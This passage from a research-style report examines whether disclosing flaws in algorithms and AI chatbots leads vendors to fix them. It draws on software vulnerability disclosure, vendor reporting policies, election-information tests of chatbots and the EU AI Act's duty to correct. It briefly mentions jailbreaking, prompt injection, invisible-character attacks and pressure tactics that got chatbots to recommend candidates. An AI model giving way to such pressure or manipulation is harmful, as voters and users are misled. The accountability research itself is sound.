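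The ministry wants the service to resume using OxRec after making all the improvements, because it believes the tool makes advice more consistent and efficient. In answers to parliamentary questions, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) said the service was also investigating whether any part of OxRec discriminates, but noted that the law can allow the use of income and neighbourhood under strict conditions.

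The inspectorate recommended that the service validate its algorithms regularly, check the software after every change and report on its progress every six months. The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, but the Act's requirements will not apply to it until 2030.

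## What research beyond these cases shows about disclosure and repair

The best-known flaw findings are a poor guide to how often publication leads to a fix. Calculating that rate would require a list of every published finding and a record of what happened after each one, and nobody appears to have compiled this. The famous cases could overstate or understate the rate, because dramatic repairs and stubborn refusals both attract attention, while flaws that a vendor quietly fixes after an email and flaws that everybody ignores leave little trace.

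### Attempts to count

Reviews of algorithm audits come closest to a full list of published flaw findings. For *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) screened more than 500 articles and found 62 audits. Bandy sorted them by the kind of problem they exposed, the field, the company and the method, but not by how the company responded. Tracing the outcomes of all 62 would be manageable and would give a rough first estimate of how often such findings lead to fixes. The estimate might not hold for hospital or court software, because the review covers public-facing algorithms, such as those used in search and advertising.

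Incident databases are larger but less suitable. Richards and colleagues examined the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025. The database's editors had tagged responses to 48 of them, but only five of the tagged reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The others mostly quoted a company's reply to a journalist or described what victims, schools or lawmakers had done. The official statements included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had started posting racist messages, and Google's admission that its Gemini chatbot had produced historically inaccurate pictures. Both companies promised to improve, but neither explained what it would do differently.

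The editors rely on news stories, almost all in English, and began tagging responses only in 2023, so we can't conclude that companies ignore 95% of incidents.

In the database, companies that had both built and deployed the system were involved in 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. This is surprising, since they had no one else to blame. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get better responses than individuals. Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month when its AI harmed an organisation, but it responded to the public about Tay with a blog post. Two incidents can't establish a pattern, but organisations usually have lawyers and a contract, which may help them get a response.

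### How software security handles disclosure

Researchers know much more about repairs to ordinary software, because public catalogues give each known security vulnerability its own entry. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, trace the practice of coordinated disclosure back about 30 years. It typically works like this:

1. A researcher finds a weakness that an attacker could exploit and reports it privately to the vendor, with instructions for reproducing it.
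2. The vendor confirms the problem, judges how serious it is and starts work on a patch.
3. If several vendors' products share the weakness, or the vendor doesn't reply, a coordinator can step in. One of the main coordinators is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University.
4. The vendor releases the patch, and the vulnerability gets an identifier in a public catalogue.
5. The researcher publishes the details. Many researchers set a deadline at the start and publish on that date even if there is no patch.

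The deadline is a compromise. If the researcher publishes too early, attackers learn about the weakness before customers can protect themselves. But if the researcher waits indefinitely, the vendor has little reason to hurry, and someone else may already be exploiting it.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to measure the effect of disclosure. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch. Immediate disclosure led vendors to release patches almost 29 days sooner. A journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, followed in 2010.

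This is good evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, although it doesn't come from an experiment. People may have published some kinds of vulnerability sooner than others. The evidence also doesn't show that immediate publication is best for customers, who remain exposed until the patch arrives.

Vendors patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors were also faster when CERT/CC handled the case. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and gave them useful analysis. If so, a trusted intermediary can speed up repairs without adding legal force.

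Studies of flaw repair depend on good records of unrepaired flaws as well as repaired ones. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, combined data from a national vulnerability database, government alerts and vendors' websites. They used survival analysis, a method from medicine that can include flaws that haven't been patched yet. The same method would suit AI flaw findings if someone recorded when each finding was published and when, if ever, a re-test showed an improvement.

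### Why AI flaws don't fit the same process

A security researcher can usually check a patch by trying the same attack again, but AI flaws are often a matter of degree. A face classifier whose error rate for darker-skinned women falls from about 35% to about 2% still makes errors, and there is no obvious rate at which the flaw is fixed. The vendor may also deny that there is a flaw, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. A change that helps one group may make the scores worse for another, as PATTERN's reviewers found.

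Publishing a security hole also puts more urgent pressure on the vendor, because it tells criminals how to break in. Criminals can't use the finding that a sepsis alert misses two thirds of cases in that way. The vendor has to worry about its reputation, its customers and perhaps a regulator, but it can often wait. For the same reason, researchers have less need to keep such a finding secret. Advance notice, such as Buolamwini and Gebru gave before naming the companies, mainly gives the vendor time to check the result and prepare a repair.

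Vendors' policies show how poorly the security process fits AI problems. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded reports of particular problems.

| Problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
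|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (slipping instructions into a model's input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (stating false information as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The policies readily accept reports of problems that resemble ordinary security holes. They accept reports of wrong or harmful answers much less readily, although most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned content safety.

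Some of the vendors' reasons are fair. OpenAI's policy describes certain problems as ones that "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta's excludes some that "cannot consistently be reproduced". An engineer who gets a false answer from a chatbot may get a correct one by asking again, and can't retrain the model for every complaint. But a flaw that is hard to reproduce may still be easy to measure over a thousand answers. If a chatbot gets a third of voting questions wrong, the finding is that error rate, and a form designed for a single reproducible bug is the wrong place to report it.

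Even a conventional security report may achieve little. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues told the makers of several commercial language models that one invisible character could disrupt the models. Boucher's team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

### Reporting flaws in general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, add another difficulty because many companies build products on the same model, and one flaw can affect models from several developers. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know that some of these reporting systems existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted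 anonymous reports.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same weakness. A researcher who wants to alert every affected company must usually fill in a separate form for each one. Most forms ask only for the model's name, but developers told the team that they also needed the version and how the person had accessed it, for instance through a website or another company's product. Without those details, the developer may be unable to find the flaw, and nobody can later run a comparable re-test.

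Longpre and colleagues conclude that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" flaw reporting in software security. They built a form that can send one report to many developers, coordinators and databases at once. It accepts any kind of flaw, whether or not an attacker could exploit it, as Longpre and others proposed in 2025. The form should save researchers time and make it harder for a developer to claim it never heard about a problem. It is unknown whether the form leads to more repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave even its effect on the number of reports to future research.

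Researchers also need protection from the companies they test. Many vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test their products in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends extending this protection to people who probe AI systems for failures, along with standard report templates and clear rules for testing. Even with a safe harbour, a researcher who asks a chatbot 10,000 questions to measure its error rate may not be covered if the policy excludes hallucinations.

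### What makes an audit effective

Birhane and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed audits by academics and others and found that academic audits tended to produce the most observable change when they publicly named their targets and drew attention from the press, activists and regulators. This fits the evidence from software security that publicity speeds up repairs. But a company that works privately with auditors may make changes that outsiders never see, and Birhane and colleagues say such collaborations can lead to reform inside the organisation.

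Some of the clearest responses to published findings have been to withdraw a dataset. Researchers withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection used to train image software, after an audit. Microsoft discontinued a dataset of celebrities' faces after a Financial Times investigation. Taking down a dataset is much easier than repairing a product that hospitals or courts rely on, so these examples may make audits look more effective than they usually are. People who have already downloaded a withdrawn dataset can also keep using it.

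A regulator can add a penalty. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the example of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which fined TikTok for misusing children's data. Drawing on Birhane and colleagues, the paper also says that auditors should decide in advance what an audit should achieve, because measuring a system's performance is not enough to hold anyone accountable.

Ordinary users also find flaws, and they sometimes respond without waiting for the vendor. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how guests on Booking.com noticed that the site's formula rated hotels higher than they had intended and began adjusting their answers to bring the ratings down. The workaround helped people who knew about it, but it didn't change the formula and made the ratings harder for everyone else to interpret. Businesses instead responded to Yelp's review filter with close to 700 lawsuits.

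### Two tests of chatbots before elections

One of the best tests of whether disclosure changes a chatbot comes from Germany, where Thuringia and Saxony held state elections on 1 September 2024 and Brandenburg on 22 September. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, asked Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and two OpenAI models about all three elections. It reported its findings to the companies before the first two elections, then checked for changes before the third.

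AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that only Microsoft's product changed in response. Copilot blocked about 35% of the questions in August and about 80% later. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 still got about 30% wrong, and GPT-4o about 14%. Gemini's error rate rose from 45% to 60%.

Because the other models did not improve over the same weeks, a general advance in chatbots can't explain the change in Copilot. Microsoft might have planned to tighten its filter anyway, but then it would have had good reason to do so before the first two elections. The disclosure therefore probably caused the change. But the fix made Copilot refuse more questions rather than answer them better. It was also uneven, and Copilot blocked as few as 2% of some questions about parties and candidates.

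AlgorithmWatch could test Copilot as the public used it, but had to test the Google and OpenAI models through their developer APIs because of technical restrictions. Gemini's browser version blocked nearly all election questions, so ordinary users would rarely have seen the errors found through the API.

The same issue arose before the American midterms in November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) tested seven AI products for *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate on these questions was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

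NPR published the companies' replies the day before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, where some safeguards may not have been active. The German results show that this concern is reasonable. But the nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Publishing that comparison would let others judge how much the API affected the one-in-three figure.

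Microsoft said it had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions". The statement as quoted gives no error rate, so it doesn't show whether Copilot became more accurate, refused more questions or changed in some other way. A re-test would have to count refusals as well as errors, because a voter who gets no answer may also miss a deadline. Refusals can also differ by language. In the nonprofit's study, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

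Anthropic did report a product change, but for a different problem. NPR had found that Claude and three other chatbots would suggest candidates if users pressed them, for instance by claiming to be in a hurry. Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions to handle requests for voting advice better. A month after the election, the company said in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. A link to an election office is useful to a careful voter, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot's accompanying answer was wrong.

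The nonprofit released its figures only eight days before the election, which left the companies little time to make changes and researchers little time to check them. It planned a final report with data through Election Day. If that report repeats the October questions, it could show whether Copilot or Claude improved in time to help voters. A test before the next election could measure the same kind of error, but it would need new questions because the dates and candidates would be different.

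### The European duty to correct

Disclosure would have more effect if the law required vendors to act on what they learned. Article 20 of the EU AI Act will require this when a provider has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act. The provider must correct or withdraw the system and tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. If the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes.

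Under this rule, a dated flaw report could become legal evidence. A provider that had received a report with the version and the steps to reproduce the flaw would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to suspect a problem. The duty to tell deployers could also help hospitals and police forces that would otherwise keep using a system, unaware of a flaw its maker had confirmed.

But the duty applies only when a system breaches the Act, and a published flaw may not be a breach. A provider could accept a study's figures and still argue that its system complied, much as Optum defended its software as an accurate predictor of cost. Someone would then have to decide whether the error rate was too high or the difference between groups too large. That is easier when a system plainly fails to perform as documented than when experts disagree about the right measure.

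The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, also delayed this duty by postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Article 20 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, a vendor that learns of a flaw may have duties under other laws, such as those on medical devices or data protection, but not under this article. Even after those dates, Article 20 will cover only high-risk systems, so it probably won't apply to a general chatbot that gives voters the wrong registration deadline.
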